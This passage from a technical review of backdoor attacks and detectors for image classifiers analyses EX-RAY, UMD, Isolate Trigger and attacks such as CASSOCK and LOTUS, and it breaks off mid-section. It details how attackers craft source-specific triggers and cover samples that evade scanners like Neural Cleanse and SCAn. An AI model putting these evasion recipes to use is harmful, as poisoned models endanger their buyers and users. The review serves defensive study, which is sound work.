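A generous limit on trigger size produces many more false positives. The attackers' polygon triggers in the second TrojAI round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. They estimate that up to 40% of the clean models in that round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. For the third round, the organisers trained the models on deliberately perturbed images, which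 moves the classes further apart and suppresses natural triggers.

A natural trigger is arguably still a weakness, since anybody can print a junco's beak and stick it on something. Liu and colleagues agree that users should know about it, but they argue that a model with natural triggers is usable with care, whereas one with a planted backdoor is malicious. Planted and natural triggers also respond differently to repair. When they retrained five clean and five backdoored models on triggered images with correct labels, the average planted trigger grew from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by one point. The average natural trigger grew only from 26 to 60, and accuracy fell by almost three points.

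### Which features does the trigger use?

EX-RAY starts from a trigger that ABS or Neural Cleanse has inverted to move images from a source class $V$ to a target class $T$. It checks whether the trigger uses the same features that distinguish $V$ from $T$ in ordinary pictures. If it does, as with the junco's beak, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural and discards it. K-Arm's symmetry check has the same purpose but compares only how fast triggers shrink from $V$ to $T$ and from $T$ to $V$.

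The comparison takes place inside the network, by default at the second-to-last convolutional layer. This layer produces a stack of feature maps, each of which records where in the picture one learnt feature appears. Write $g$ for the part of the network up to this layer and $h$ for the rest, so that the model computes $h(g(x))$. A mask $M$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each feature map. For an image $x_V$ of class $V$ and an image $x_T$ of class $T$, EX-RAY looks for the mask with the smallest sum that satisfies

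$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_V) + M\odot g(x_T)\big) = T$$

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_T) + M\odot g(x_V)\big) = V$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each feature map by its number. Under the first condition, copying the masked features from the $T$ image into the $V$ image changes the model's answer to $T$. Under the second, copying them from the $V$ image into the $T$ image changes the answer to $V$.

A mask of all ones swaps everything, so it meets both conditions if the model classifies the two images correctly. EX-RAY starts from that mask and shrinks it by gradient descent. If either condition starts to fail, the optimiser gives it much more weight until it holds again. With $m$ images per class there are $m^2$ possible pairs, so EX-RAY pairs the images at random and optimises one mask over $m$ pairs.

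It does this twice. The mask $M_1$ separates clean images of $V$ from clean images of $T$. The mask $M_2$ separates clean images of $V$ from the same images with the inverted trigger. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},\, M_{2,i}) \;>\; \beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\; \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big), \qquad \beta = 0.8$$

Take the two pairs from the invented K-Arm scan, and suppose that the layer has only five feature maps:

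| Pair | Mask between the classes | Mask for the trigger | Overlap | Smaller sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 limit → 50 limit | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.88 |
| stop → 80 limit | 0.8, 0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.23 |

The trigger between the two speed limits uses the features that distinguish them, so EX-RAY discards it. The trigger on the stop sign relies mainly on the fifth feature map, which does not help distinguish the two signs, so EX-RAY reports a backdoor.

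Two masks can also have the same effect while using different feature maps, especially when the defender has few images. EX-RAY therefore also swaps the masks. It counts the trigger as natural, despite the poor overlap, if $M_1$ also separates clean images from triggered ones and $M_2$ also separates the two classes, each with more than 80% accuracy in both directions.

Requiring both directions matters because a trigger can suppress the features of $V$ instead of adding features of $T$. A mask that only has to turn $V$ into $T$ may miss those features. Measuring only the distance between the triggered images and the target class inside the network does not work either. In one example, that distance was 0.59 for a planted trigger and 0.74 for a natural one, although the natural trigger should have been closer.

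### Fewer false alarms, but more missed backdoors

Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on the TrojAI training sets with ABS as the first scanner. They included backdoors triggered by a photo filter, for which ABS inverts an image transformation instead of a patch.

| Models | Backdoors found, ABS | Backdoors found, with EX-RAY | False alarms, ABS | False alarms, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
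| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

The fourth round matters most here because all its backdoors were source-specific. On the polygon triggers, EX-RAY cut the share of clean models flagged from 70% to 11%, and the share of backdoors found fell from 96% to 73%. Liu and colleagues had set generous size limits so that ABS would miss few backdoors, which also gave EX-RAY more false alarms to remove. Still, EX-RAY did better than simpler filters on the same triggers. The best of the methods that rank neurons by importance raised 52 false alarms on these models, one fewer than EX-RAY, but kept only 85 of the backdoors.

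EX-RAY also helped Neural Cleanse. On the polygon models of the second round, it cut false alarms from 332 to 73, but correct detections also fell from 180 to 127. EX-RAY can only remove alarms, so it cannot recover a backdoor that the first scanner missed. It takes about 12 seconds per trigger and 95 seconds per model, on top of the 337 seconds for ABS.

On the competition's hidden fourth-round models, after tuning on the training sets, EX-RAY raised the AUC of ABS from 0.55 to 0.90, level with K-Arm. The gains in the other two rounds are harder to judge because the reported baselines differ. Liu and colleagues report AUCs of 0.74 and 0.82 for ABS alone, while the K-Arm paper reports 0.53 and 0.56. The two teams probably ran ABS with different settings.

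Because EX-RAY doesn't rely on trigger size, a scanner can combine it with a much higher size limit to look for large triggers. Liu and colleagues tried this on a composite attack, whose trigger combines features of ordinary objects, such as a car and an airplane. ABS with the higher limit flagged all five backdoored models, but also all 20 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY cut the false alarms to four, and the scanner still flagged all five backdoored models. The peer-reviewed version, *Complex Backdoor Detection*, reports 80% to 88% accuracy on complex attacks, compared with 50% to 70% for other methods.

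EX-RAY can miss a backdoor when the trigger shares features with the target class. In one TrojAI model, the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was white or red, and EX-RAY classified the attacker's trigger, a red polygon, as natural. An attacker who knows about the method could choose such a combination on purpose, since a source-specific attacker can choose the source, target and trigger together. EX-RAY can also flag a clean model. If two clean classes are nearly identical, an arbitrary smudge may be enough to make the model confuse them, even if it doesn't resemble any feature that distinguishes them.

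Liu and colleagues tested a different adaptive attack, which trains the network to produce nearly the same feature maps for triggered images as for clean images of the target class. At moderate strength, the scanner still caught the backdoored model but also flagged 20% of the 20 clean models. At a higher strength, it flagged 65% of the clean models, and the backdoored model's accuracy fell from 89% to 82%. They tried each strength on only one backdoored model, and the attack requires control over training.

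### When every label is a target

EX-RAY evaluates one pair of classes at a time. An all-to-all backdoor leaves evidence across many pairs, because a single trigger maps every class to a different one, such as each digit to the next.

This breaks both of the label-outlier scanner's assumptions about the classes, because the trigger sends only one source class to each label and leaves no clean labels for comparison.

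An experiment by Wang and colleagues isolates the problem of having too few clean labels. They gave each infected traffic-sign label its own universal trigger, which worked from every class. Detection became very difficult once they infected more than eight of the 43 labels, or 19%. The scanner could handle up to three infected labels out of ten in the digit model and 375 out of 1,283 in the large face-recognition model. Beyond those limits the comparison between labels failed, though the inversion still worked and the infected traffic-sign labels still had smaller triggers than the rest.

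In the invented classifier with labels A to J, the median trigger size was 69 and A's anomaly index was 7.7 when only A was infected. If A to E all had triggers of size 12, the median would fall to 41, halfway between 12 and the smallest clean size of 70. The MAD would rise to 29, and every infected label would have an index of 0.67. Real sizes vary more than the invented ones, so detection can fail well before half the labels are infected.

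If a scanner compares ordered class pairs instead of labels, most of the items compared are clean again, because an all-to-all backdoor on $K$ classes uses only $K$ of the $K(K-1)$ pairs. That is 11% for ten classes and 2.4% for 43. But the pairs also include all the natural triggers between similar classes.

### UMD: trying one pair's trigger on another

*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses the fact that all the class pairs in such a backdoor share one trigger. If the scanner inverts a trigger for one pair, the result should resemble the attacker's trigger and therefore work on the other pairs. By contrast, a natural trigger from cat to dog contains something dog-like, which should not turn a ship into a truck.

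UMD, short for unsupervised model detection, covers any backdoor in which one trigger sends some set of source classes to targets of the attacker's choice. A source class can have only one target, but several sources may share one. The scanner first inverts a trigger $\delta_a$ for every pair $a=(s,t)$. It then measures how well the trigger for one pair $a_i$ transfers to another pair $a_j=(s_j,t_j)$:

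$$T_{a_i a_j} = \text{share of clean images } x \text{ from } s_j \text{ with } f(\delta_{a_i}(x)) = t_j$$

Xiang and colleagues prove that, if the attack always succeeds and the inversion is optimal, a trigger inverted for a backdoored pair transfers to other backdoored pairs at least as well as to clean ones. They expect that, in practice, backdoored pairs will form a group whose triggers work throughout the group but rarely outside it.

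To find such a group, UMD scores each candidate set $\hat{A}$ of pairs by

$$H(\hat{A}) = \min_{a\in\hat{A}} \frac{\sum_{a'\in\hat{A}\setminus a}(T_{aa'}+T_{a'a})}{2(|\hat{A}|-1)} \;-\; \max_{a\notin\hat{A}} \frac{\sum_{a'\in\hat{A}} T_{a'a}}{|\hat{A}|}$$

The first term is the average transfer, in both directions, between the weakest class pair in the set and the rest of the set. The second is the average transfer from the set to the outside pair on which the set's triggers work best. Without the second term, UMD would tend to choose only the two pairs with the strongest mutual transfer and leave out the backdoor's other pairs.

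Suppose a trigger turns A into B, B into C and C into D, while the similar classes G and H have a small natural trigger between them. Each row shows how often the trigger inverted for one pair works on the others:

| Trigger inverted for | A → B | B → C | C → D | G → H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B → C | 0.8 | – | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C → D | 0.9 | 0.8 | – | 0.0 |
| G → H | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | – |

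For the set of A → B and B → C, both terms are 0.85 because the triggers work equally well on the excluded pair C → D, so the score is 0. Adding C → D leaves the first term at 0.85 and lowers the second to 0.10, which raises the score to 0.75. If G → H were also added, it would be the weakest member, and the score would fall to 0.08 even if no trigger worked on any other pair. UMD therefore picks the three backdoored pairs, however small the natural trigger is.

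Checking every possible set of class pairs would take too long. UMD starts with two pairs whose triggers transfer well, then adds pairs one at a time, each time choosing the one that gives the best score, until it has as many pairs as there are classes. Of the sets built along the way, it picks the one with the highest score. It runs this search from five starting points and keeps the best result.

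### Testing the group for small triggers

UMD always selects a group, even in a clean model, so it still has to decide whether the group is suspicious. Here it returns to trigger size. Let $z_a$ be the size of the trigger for pair $a$, and $\sigma$ the MAD of the reciprocals $1/z_a$ over the pairs outside the group. The score is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{med}_{a\in\hat{A}}(1/z_a) - \operatorname{med}_{a\notin\hat{A}}(1/z_a)}{1.4826\,\sigma}$$

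As in the 2019 pair detector, the estimate of normal sizes excludes the suspicious pairs, and the threshold rises with the number of pairs, from about 3.2 for ten classes to 4.0 for 43. Taking the median within the group prevents a single natural trigger from causing an alarm.

Xiang and colleagues also ran the outlier test on the sizes of all pairs without selecting a group. It flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 models, even at a nominal confidence level of 99.9%. One reason is natural triggers. Another is that the threshold assumes a normal distribution, while reciprocals of sizes tend to have a longer tail on the high side, where small triggers fall. With group selection, UMD passed nine of the ten clean models and found 38 of 40 backdoored ones.

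### Results and cost

The main comparison used 280 backdoored models. Half of the attacks on CIFAR-10 used a faint X across the whole image, and the other half used a small patch. UMD searched for both kinds of trigger. The table shows the share of backdoored CIFAR-10 models that each scanner found, with 20 models in each column. "Five pairs" means five source classes, each with its own target.

| Method | Universal | Two pairs | Five pairs | Eight pairs | All-to-all | Clean models passed |
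|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 2019 pair detector | 55% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 90% | 70% | 65% | 45% | set to 95% |
| UMD | 90% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 95% | 90% |

Neural Cleanse flagged 40% of the clean models, a larger share than it flagged in any group of models with more than one target class. The 2019 pair detector, which assumes a single target class, had passed all 25 clean models in its own tests but passed only 70% of the clean models here.

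K-Arm comes closest to UMD. On average, it detected 74% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10, 87% on traffic signs and 77% on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, while UMD detected 91%, 91% and 85%. Xiang and colleagues set K-Arm's size limits using models they knew to be clean or backdoored. This gave K-Arm an advantage, but it also held its false alarms to 5%, while UMD flagged four of the 30 clean models, or 13%. UMD's four-point lead on traffic signs could be due to its looser threshold. Its lead on all-to-all backdoors, 95% to 45% on CIFAR-10, is too large for that explanation.

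UMD also identifies which class pairs are backdoored. In the all-to-all models it detected, it found 98% of the backdoored pairs on CIFAR-10, 86% on traffic signs and 65% on Imagenette, where natural triggers probably interfered. Retraining CIFAR-10 models on the pairs it identified cut the average attack success rate to 11% or less, with little loss of accuracy. Xiang and colleagues also extended UMD to models with three separate universal triggers by selecting several groups in turn. It found 28 of the 30 triggers in ten such models and wrongly reported two groups.

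Inversion on too many clean images tends to produce triggers that contain real features of the target class, and these triggers then transfer between clean pairs that share that target. UMD used only 10 images per class for faint patterns and 20 for patches.

On one graphics card, a scan took 0.3 hours for CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours for traffic signs and 4.3 hours for Imagenette. That is about 12 seconds per pair on CIFAR-10 and nearly three minutes on Imagenette, which has larger images. At the Imagenette rate, scanning every pair in a model with 1,000 ImageNet classes would take more than five years. The table of transfer values would also grow from about 8,000 entries for ten classes to about a trillion. Xiang and colleagues suggest speeding up the inversion with the methods from K-Arm or L-RED, but this would not make the table smaller.

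### A backdoor with only one pair

UMD found eight of ten backdoors with one source and one target on CIFAR-10, although such a backdoor seems to give it no other class pairs to compare. Xiang and colleagues attribute these detections to leakage, which exceeded 80% for some other classes and provided the extra pairs that UMD needed.

The trigger sizes for class pairs in *EX-RAY* show a similar effect. The attacker had planted a trigger only from automobile to airplane, but the average size of triggers from any class to airplane was 31, compared with 62 in the clean model. A trigger of size 21 was enough from ship to airplane, the same as for the attacker's pair.

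Cover samples are designed to remove this leakage, and Xiang and colleagues don't describe using any. If a TaCT trigger works on one source class and on 5% of images elsewhere, the trigger inverted for that pair should transfer to almost no other pair. UMD would then have no basis for putting the backdoored pair in its group. Even if it did, the other pairs in the group would be clean, and their trigger sizes would determine the median. The median would therefore hide a lone backdoor, just as it hides a lone natural trigger. With several source classes, cover samples should interfere less with detection, since the attacker's own pairs would still share the trigger.

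### Scanners from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still assumes a universal backdoor. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that assigns the target label to any input with the trigger, which leaves out source-specific backdoors. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that many detectors look for a change that raises a label's average probability over images from the other classes. For the attacker's target label, both the trigger and the class's natural features raise this average, but a clean class's natural features alone can raise its average as much. A source-specific trigger would probably stand out even less, because it works on few of those images.

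*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) presents a detector for networks whose units communicate in pulses. The detector normally tests only the most suspicious class, so it needs a separately calibrated threshold for all-to-all backdoors. The experiment compared ten clean models with ten all-to-all models, in which the trigger worked only 64% of the time. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), Wang, Tian and colleagues report that attacks with several targets withstand state-of-the-art defences. They raised the attack success rate by an average of 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 16.4% on CIFAR-100 by choosing more carefully which classes to group and which targets to give them.

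Two other scanners allow for the source class in their design. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes the attacker's target as a function of the image's true label, so its definition covers all-to-all backdoors as well as universal ones. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) returns a list of suspected source-target pairs.

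## CASSOCK: reducing leakage to other classes

UMD and possibly L-RED detect single-source backdoors partly because the triggers leak to other classes. Leakage can also expose a backdoor by accident. For example, a face-recognition system with a sunglasses trigger may mistake a stranger in similar sunglasses for an administrator. Cover samples reduce leakage, but too many also weaken the trigger on the source class. CASSOCK, an attack posted in 2022, changes the triggers in the poisoned and cover samples to avoid this trade-off and evade SCAn.

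### Why success and leakage rise together

An ordinary source-specific attack puts the same trigger on the mislabelled images and on the cover samples. A simplified model shows why this causes trouble. Suppose that on a clean image the correct label's score is ahead of the target label's by a margin $h$. The trigger closes the gap by an amount $u$ on any image, and by a further $w$ on images of the source class. The attacker wants

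$$u + w > h \;\text{ on source images}, \qquad u < h \;\text{ on all others}$$

Mislabelled images push $u+w$ up, which the network can do most easily by raising $u$, since that doesn't require recognising the source class. Cover samples push $u$ down. Because margins differ from image to image, a higher $u$ flips more images of every class and a lower $u$ flips fewer, unless $w$ changes enough to compensate.

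In CASSOCK's CIFAR-10 experiments, raising the share of poisoned data from 10% to 60% while keeping cover data at 10% increased both the attack success rate and the leakage. With poisoned data fixed at 10%, adding more cover data lowered both. Its hardest case was a face-recognition model that was supposed to misidentify George Robertson as Colin Powell when he wore sunglasses. With leakage held at zero, the ordinary attack worked only 48.7% of the time.

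The trade-off isn't always this severe. In Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, extra cover samples cut the leakage without lowering the success rate.

### A faint trigger on the poisoned images

CASSOCK's first change is to make the trigger partly transparent on the mislabelled images but leave it opaque on the cover samples. On MNIST, the mislabelled digits get a grey square and the cover samples get a black one. If $\Delta$ is the trigger and $\alpha$ is a number below 1, a clean image $x$ becomes $x+\alpha\Delta$ when it is mislabelled and $x+\Delta$ when it is a cover sample.

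In the simplified model, let the trigger's effect be proportional to its strength. Training then asks for

$$\alpha\,(u+w) > h \;\text{ on source images}, \qquad u < h \;\text{ on all others}$$

With $\alpha = 1/4$ and equal margins, $u+w$ must exceed $4h$ while $u$ stays below $h$, so $w$ must exceed $3h$. An ordinary attack could succeed with $w$ only slightly above zero. The transparent trigger therefore forces the network to rely much more on the source class. It also closes less than a quarter of the margin on an image from another class, so it is far from leaking to that class.

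But the network doesn't have to respond in proportion. During training, faint triggers appear only on source images and opaque ones only on other images. The network could therefore fit all of these images by learning to assign the target label when the square is faint and ignore the square when it is opaque, whatever the image's class. It would then assign the target label to any image with a faint square.

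The reported leakage probably doesn't rule this out. CASSOCK measured performance on 2,000 new poisoned samples and 2,000 new cover samples. If the new cover samples were made like the training ones, they carried the opaque trigger. A more informative test would put the faint trigger, which is the one the attacker uses, on images from the other classes.

### Trigger content from the target class

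The second change concerns what the trigger shows. CASSOCK takes its content from the target class, not the source class. The designers choose ten clean images that the model assigns to the target label with high confidence and look for the parts that matter most. They do so by finding a small mask $M$ that solves

$$\min_M \sum_x \ell\big(y_t,\, f(M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot \text{noise})\big) + \lambda\,\lVert M\rVert$$

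The first term requires the model to keep returning the target label $y_t$ when noise replaces everything outside the mask. The second term keeps the mask small. For the digit 5, the result is a few blocks of pixels from handwritten fives. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, people can hardly recognise what the extracted regions show.

The attacker then blends this content into other images. On MNIST, the designers joined half of one image to half of another, and on the other two datasets they pasted a cropped region into a corner. As before, source-class images with the content get the target label, and images from other classes keep their own labels.

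Features of the target class would normally make the network more likely to predict that class for any picture. The cover samples teach the network not to rely on those features alone, so it has to learn the combination of target-class features and a source-class picture. This should tie the trigger to the source class, much as ordinary cover samples do.

The larger benefit is that the backdoor is harder to detect. The poisoned images now share features with genuine members of the target class, so SCAn is less likely to split the class into two populations. A trigger search also has no unusual pattern to find.

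Mixing features this way blurs the boundary between the source and target classes. To sharpen it, CASSOCK adds a term to the training loss that gives extra weight to clean images of both classes and to poisoned images. Without this term, accuracy, attack success and leakage were all worse on all three datasets. Someone who only contributes training images can't add the term, but could still use the transparency change. A combined version of CASSOCK uses both the transparency change and feature mixing, with faint target-class content on the mislabelled images and opaque content on the cover samples.

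### Attack success, leakage and accuracy

The main tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with one source class, one target class and 5% shares of poisoned and cover data. The designers averaged six runs with randomly chosen classes. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the leakage:

| Dataset | Same trigger in both | Transparency | Target-class content | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
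| MNIST | 97.2%, 5.6% | 99.1%, 0.7% | 96.4%, 3.8% | 97.3%, 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8%, 13.7% | 95.3%, 1.5% | 93.5%, 2.7% | 96.3%, 1.7% |
| GTSRB | 93.4%, 15.1% | 95.9%, 2.3% | 94.6%, 3.5% | 96.2%, 1.9% |

Accuracy on clean images was at most 1.3 percentage points lower than a clean model's. Transparency cut the measured leakage by a factor of seven to nine and raised the success rate. The target-class content had a smaller effect, and on MNIST it slightly lowered the success rate.

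The baseline is weaker than the original TaCT attack, which had a success rate of 98.0% and leakage of 4.7% on GTSRB. Compared with those figures, the transparency version has half the leakage, but its success rate is about two points lower. This comparison is rough because the networks and the amounts of poison differed, but it suggests a smaller advantage than the table does.

The improvement on faces is more convincing. Transparent sunglasses raised the success rate from 48.7% to 86.1%, with leakage again at zero. The same idea works with other kinds of trigger. For a trigger that slightly warps the image, CASSOCK used weak warping on the poisoned images and strong warping on the cover samples. On CIFAR-10, this trigger worked 94.7% of the time, with 2.9% leakage.

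### What each defence could see

CASSOCK tests three defences that need different kinds of access. Its extended version of Neural Cleanse examines a finished model with clean images, as a buyer would. SCAn needs the poisoned training data. Februus works on live inputs, removing the part of the image that most influenced the model's answer and filling the gap with generated background.

| Defence | Dataset | Same trigger in both | Transparency | Target-class content | Combined |
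|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Neural Cleanse, models detected | CIFAR-10 | 41% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| | GTSRB | 46% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn, poisoned datasets detected | CIFAR-10 | 64% | 35% | 3% | 0% |
| | GTSRB | 61% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Februus, triggered images repaired | CIFAR-10 | 60.8% | 27.1% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| | GTSRB | 57.2% | 25.2% | 12.6% | 4.2% |

CASSOCK has been tested against Extended Neural Cleanse, a pair search of the type that Wang and colleagues proposed for source-specific backdoors. Two versions of CASSOCK evaded the scan in all 100 models per dataset.

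However, the experiment included no clean models, so the scanner's false alarm rate is unknown. With the usual threshold of 2, a pair search should flag some clean pairs in most models by chance. If one small trigger were enough to flag a model, most of the 100 models should have been flagged, whether or not the scanner could detect their backdoors. The detection rate was zero, which suggests the designers used a stricter threshold or counted only the correct pair.

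The transparency result probably reflects a weakness in the search procedure. By Neural Cleanse's measure, a faint sticker is smaller than an opaque one of the same area, so it should stand out more if the search finds it. Detection fell instead, which would make sense if transparent triggers are harder to invert, as CASSOCK suggests.

Trigger size alone may explain the result for target-class content. CASSOCK's triggers covered 1% to 5% of the image, or about 10 to 51 pixels on CIFAR-10. In the clean CIFAR-10 model that Liu and colleagues examined, a change of size 24 was enough to make the model classify cats as dogs. Even a perfect pair search might therefore find nothing unusual about a trigger near the upper end of the range, though a trigger near the lower end should still stand out.

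The CASSOCK paper doesn't test the 2019 pair detector, K-Arm or EX-RAY, although all three were available by 2022. K-Arm's symmetry check might help, since CASSOCK does nothing to make the reverse direction easier. EX-RAY would probably do badly against target-class content, because it discards triggers that use the target's own features. The results show that CASSOCK can evade one extension of Neural Cleanse, whose false alarm rate is unknown, but not that it can evade pair searches in general.

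SCAn caught 99% of the TaCT targets on traffic signs in Tang and colleagues' tests. Here it caught only 61% of the datasets with the ordinary attack, so its baseline was already weak. The further drop to 0% under the same conditions still supports the designers' claim that target-class content hides the second population.

Februus depends on finding a region responsible for the wrong answer. When the trigger consists of ordinary target-class features, both steps of the repair become less reliable. The test used 1,000 triggered images per attack and was repeated on six models, so the drop from about 60% to 5% is unlikely to be due to chance.

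A buyer can also retrain part of the model on clean images without scanning it first. In CASSOCK's tests, retraining the last four layers of CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs (passes over the retraining images) reduced the ordinary attack's success rate to 61%, while the rates for CASSOCK's versions stayed higher.

### Isolate Trigger: moving away from the source class

*Isolate Trigger* proposes a scanner that is supposed to detect CASSOCK and offers an explanation for the failures of trigger inversion. Suppose a trigger makes a face-recognition model mistake Leonardo DiCaprio for Hugh Jackman. A scanner searching for an input change that leads to the label "Hugh Jackman" tends to produce parts of Jackman's face, because the model has learnt those features much more thoroughly than the trigger. The paper calls the ordinary features of any class "source features", even when, as here, they belong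 to the target class.

The *Pick your Poison* reconstruction that looked like an airplane illustrates the same problem. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* also argues that detectors may fail when a backdoor's features are weak compared with those that distinguish the classes.

In the scanner's first stage, called Steps, it trains a generator for each clean image to produce a pattern that strengthens the image's correct label, then applies the negative of that pattern. This pushes the image away from its own class, and the scanner records which label the model returns instead. If the model quickly and repeatedly labels pictures of DiCaprio as Jackman, the scanner flags that pair as suspicious. Because Steps doesn't aim at a target label, it is less likely to produce a pattern that looks like Jackman's face.

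Steps counts these label changes for every class and splits the possible destinations into two groups to pick out the suspicious ones. It therefore covers all source classes without searching each pair of source and destination classes separately. A model that recognizes 83 celebrities from the PubFig face dataset has 6,806 such ordered pairs. Steps took 0.53 seconds per image on this model, while Neural Cleanse took about 250 seconds.

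The second stage tries to recover a more accurate trigger. It changes the input slightly and measures how much the suspect model's output moves, then subtracts the movement of a clean model $f_s$ that the defender has trained:

$$E_i = \lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert_2 - \lVert f_s(x)-f_s(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here $x_i$ is a modified copy of the image $x$. The scanner keeps the positions with mid-range values of $E_i$ and sets the rest close to zero. *Isolate Trigger* assumes that the highest values come from ordinary features, the lowest from noise, and those in between from the trigger. Its reasoning is that attackers usually add a backdoor through brief retraining at the end. The assumption is less convincing when the poison is in the training set from the start, since the network sees the trigger throughout training. This stage took 541 seconds per image on PubFig, so the scanner uses it only on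 suspects from the first stage.

### What the accuracy of 0.99 rests on

On a PubFig model with a CASSOCK backdoor, the full method classified 99% of classes correctly and found 99% of the infected ones. The second figure is more informative, because if one class out of 83 is infected, a scanner that flags nothing still classifies 82 of them correctly, which is also about 99%.

*Isolate Trigger* doesn't state how many CASSOCK models this share comes from. It lists a single attack success rate and a single clean accuracy, which suggests one model. But a model with one source and one target has at most two infected classes, and finding both would give a share of 1.00. If the scanner missed even one infected class, the share could round to 0.99 only with at least 67 infected classes. The test may have covered dozens of models, or the trigger may have worked from nearly every class, in which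 case it wasn't source-specific. The paper doesn't report leakage figures that could settle the question.

The scanner was not given the source class. It received correctly labeled clean images of all classes and returned suspected pairs, which is a fair test for a buyer.

The attack seems to have been much easier to detect than the strongest versions of CASSOCK. Neural Cleanse scored 0.95 on both measures against it, whereas the extended version had detected none of the models with target-class content. The PubFig trigger was a coloured square, so the test apparently left out the version that hides the trigger among the target's own features. The new scanner is designed to separate a trigger from those features, and target-class content would be its hardest test. The omission is surprising because Anmin Fu worked on both CASSOCK and *Isolate Trigger*.

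A separate PubFig test does include a source-specific attack, in which four triggers each caused the model to classify inputs from a small group of classes as label 0. The model also contained backdoors to other labels. The scanner's accuracy was 0.988, and it found 89% of the infected classes.

None of these figures measures how often the scanner would reject a clean model. When the researchers ran it on clean models, it found triggers that sent images to one particular label 74% to 90% of the time. They call these natural backdoors and recommend repairing them. Retraining cut the triggers' success rates to below 0.3%, but a buyer checking whether somebody tampered with the model would still have to tell natural backdoors from planted ones.

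## Triggers that work on only some images of a class

A pair search looks for one trigger that makes the model classify most images of a source class, often 99%, as the target class. An attacker can evade the search by making the trigger depend on a feature that only some images of the source class have.

Take the invented classifier with labels A to J again. The attacker still wants to turn B into A, but now divides the images of B into four equal partitions and gives each partition its own trigger of size 12. Trigger 1 flips only 25% of the images of B, so a scanner that requires 99% must find something larger. Without a backdoor, B needed a change of size 40, and the pair search may again find little below that:

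| Images used in the search | Share that trigger 1 flips | Smallest change that flips 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from partition 1 | 100% | 12 |
| 90 from partition 1, 10 from the others | 90% | a little under 40 |
| 50 from partition 1, 50 from partition 2 | 50% | about 40 |
| 25 from each partition | 25% | about 40 |

Unlike some of the classes in a per-label scan, no partition is hard to move, but each one needs a different change. The attacker therefore has to make sure the changes don't work when combined. If all four triggers still worked on the same image, a combined change of size 48 would move the whole class. With triggers of size 5, the combined change would have size 20, and the pair would stand out again.

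### LOTUS: a secret split of the source class

*LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack of this kind. The attacker controls training and delivers a finished model. A secret function assigns every image of the source class to a partition, and each partition has its own trigger, usually a small single-colour patch near the edge of the image.

The function that divides a class into partitions can use visible attributes. For one dataset, Cheng and colleagues merged related ImageNet classes and treated each original class as a partition. The merged class "birds", for example, contained four of the original bird classes.

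The other method works without such attributes. The attacker runs the source images through a publicly available network and groups their representations with K-means, a clustering method that assigns each image to the nearest group average. The attacker then trains a surrogate classifier that treats each cluster as a separate class alongside all the ordinary classes, and uses it to assign new images to partitions. On CIFAR-10, using the surrogate instead of K-means alone raised the attack success rate from 84.4% to 94.3%, apparently because the surrogate's boundaries are easier for the backdoored network to learn. People can't easily tell what the images in a partition have in common.

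With this method, the attacker has to run the surrogate on a picture before choosing the trigger. That is simple for a file sent to a face-recognition service but harder for a sticker on a stop sign, because the partition might change with the light or the camera angle. Cheng and colleagues stamped their triggers digitally, so their results don't show how well the attack would work on a road.

### Trigger focusing

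Ordinary poisoning doesn't confine a trigger to its partition. When Cheng and colleagues did no more than stamp each trigger on the matching images and change the labels, the network learned to associate every trigger with the target class. Each trigger then worked on the whole source class, and Neural Cleanse easily detected the model.

Adding cover samples inside the source class helps only partly. These images carry a trigger from the wrong partition but keep their correct label, so the network learns to ignore a wrong trigger that appears alone. However, it still tends to assign the target label to an image with both the right trigger and a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the network treats the extra trigger as noise.

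Trigger focusing adds a second kind of cover sample, which carries the right trigger together with a wrong one. For an image $x$ from partition $i$ of source class $s$, with $T_i$ as its own trigger and $t$ as the target class, the training labels are

$$x + T_i \to t, \qquad x + T_j \to s, \qquad x + T_i + T_j \to s \qquad (j \ne i)$$

The wrong trigger now counts as evidence against the target class. With $n$ partitions, each partition needs $2n-2$ kinds of cover sample, rather than the $2^n-2$ needed to cover every wrong combination. For 16 partitions, that is 30 instead of 65,534. Training also includes images from other classes that carry triggers but keep their correct labels.

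Cheng and colleagues compared the three training methods on CIFAR-10 with four partitions:

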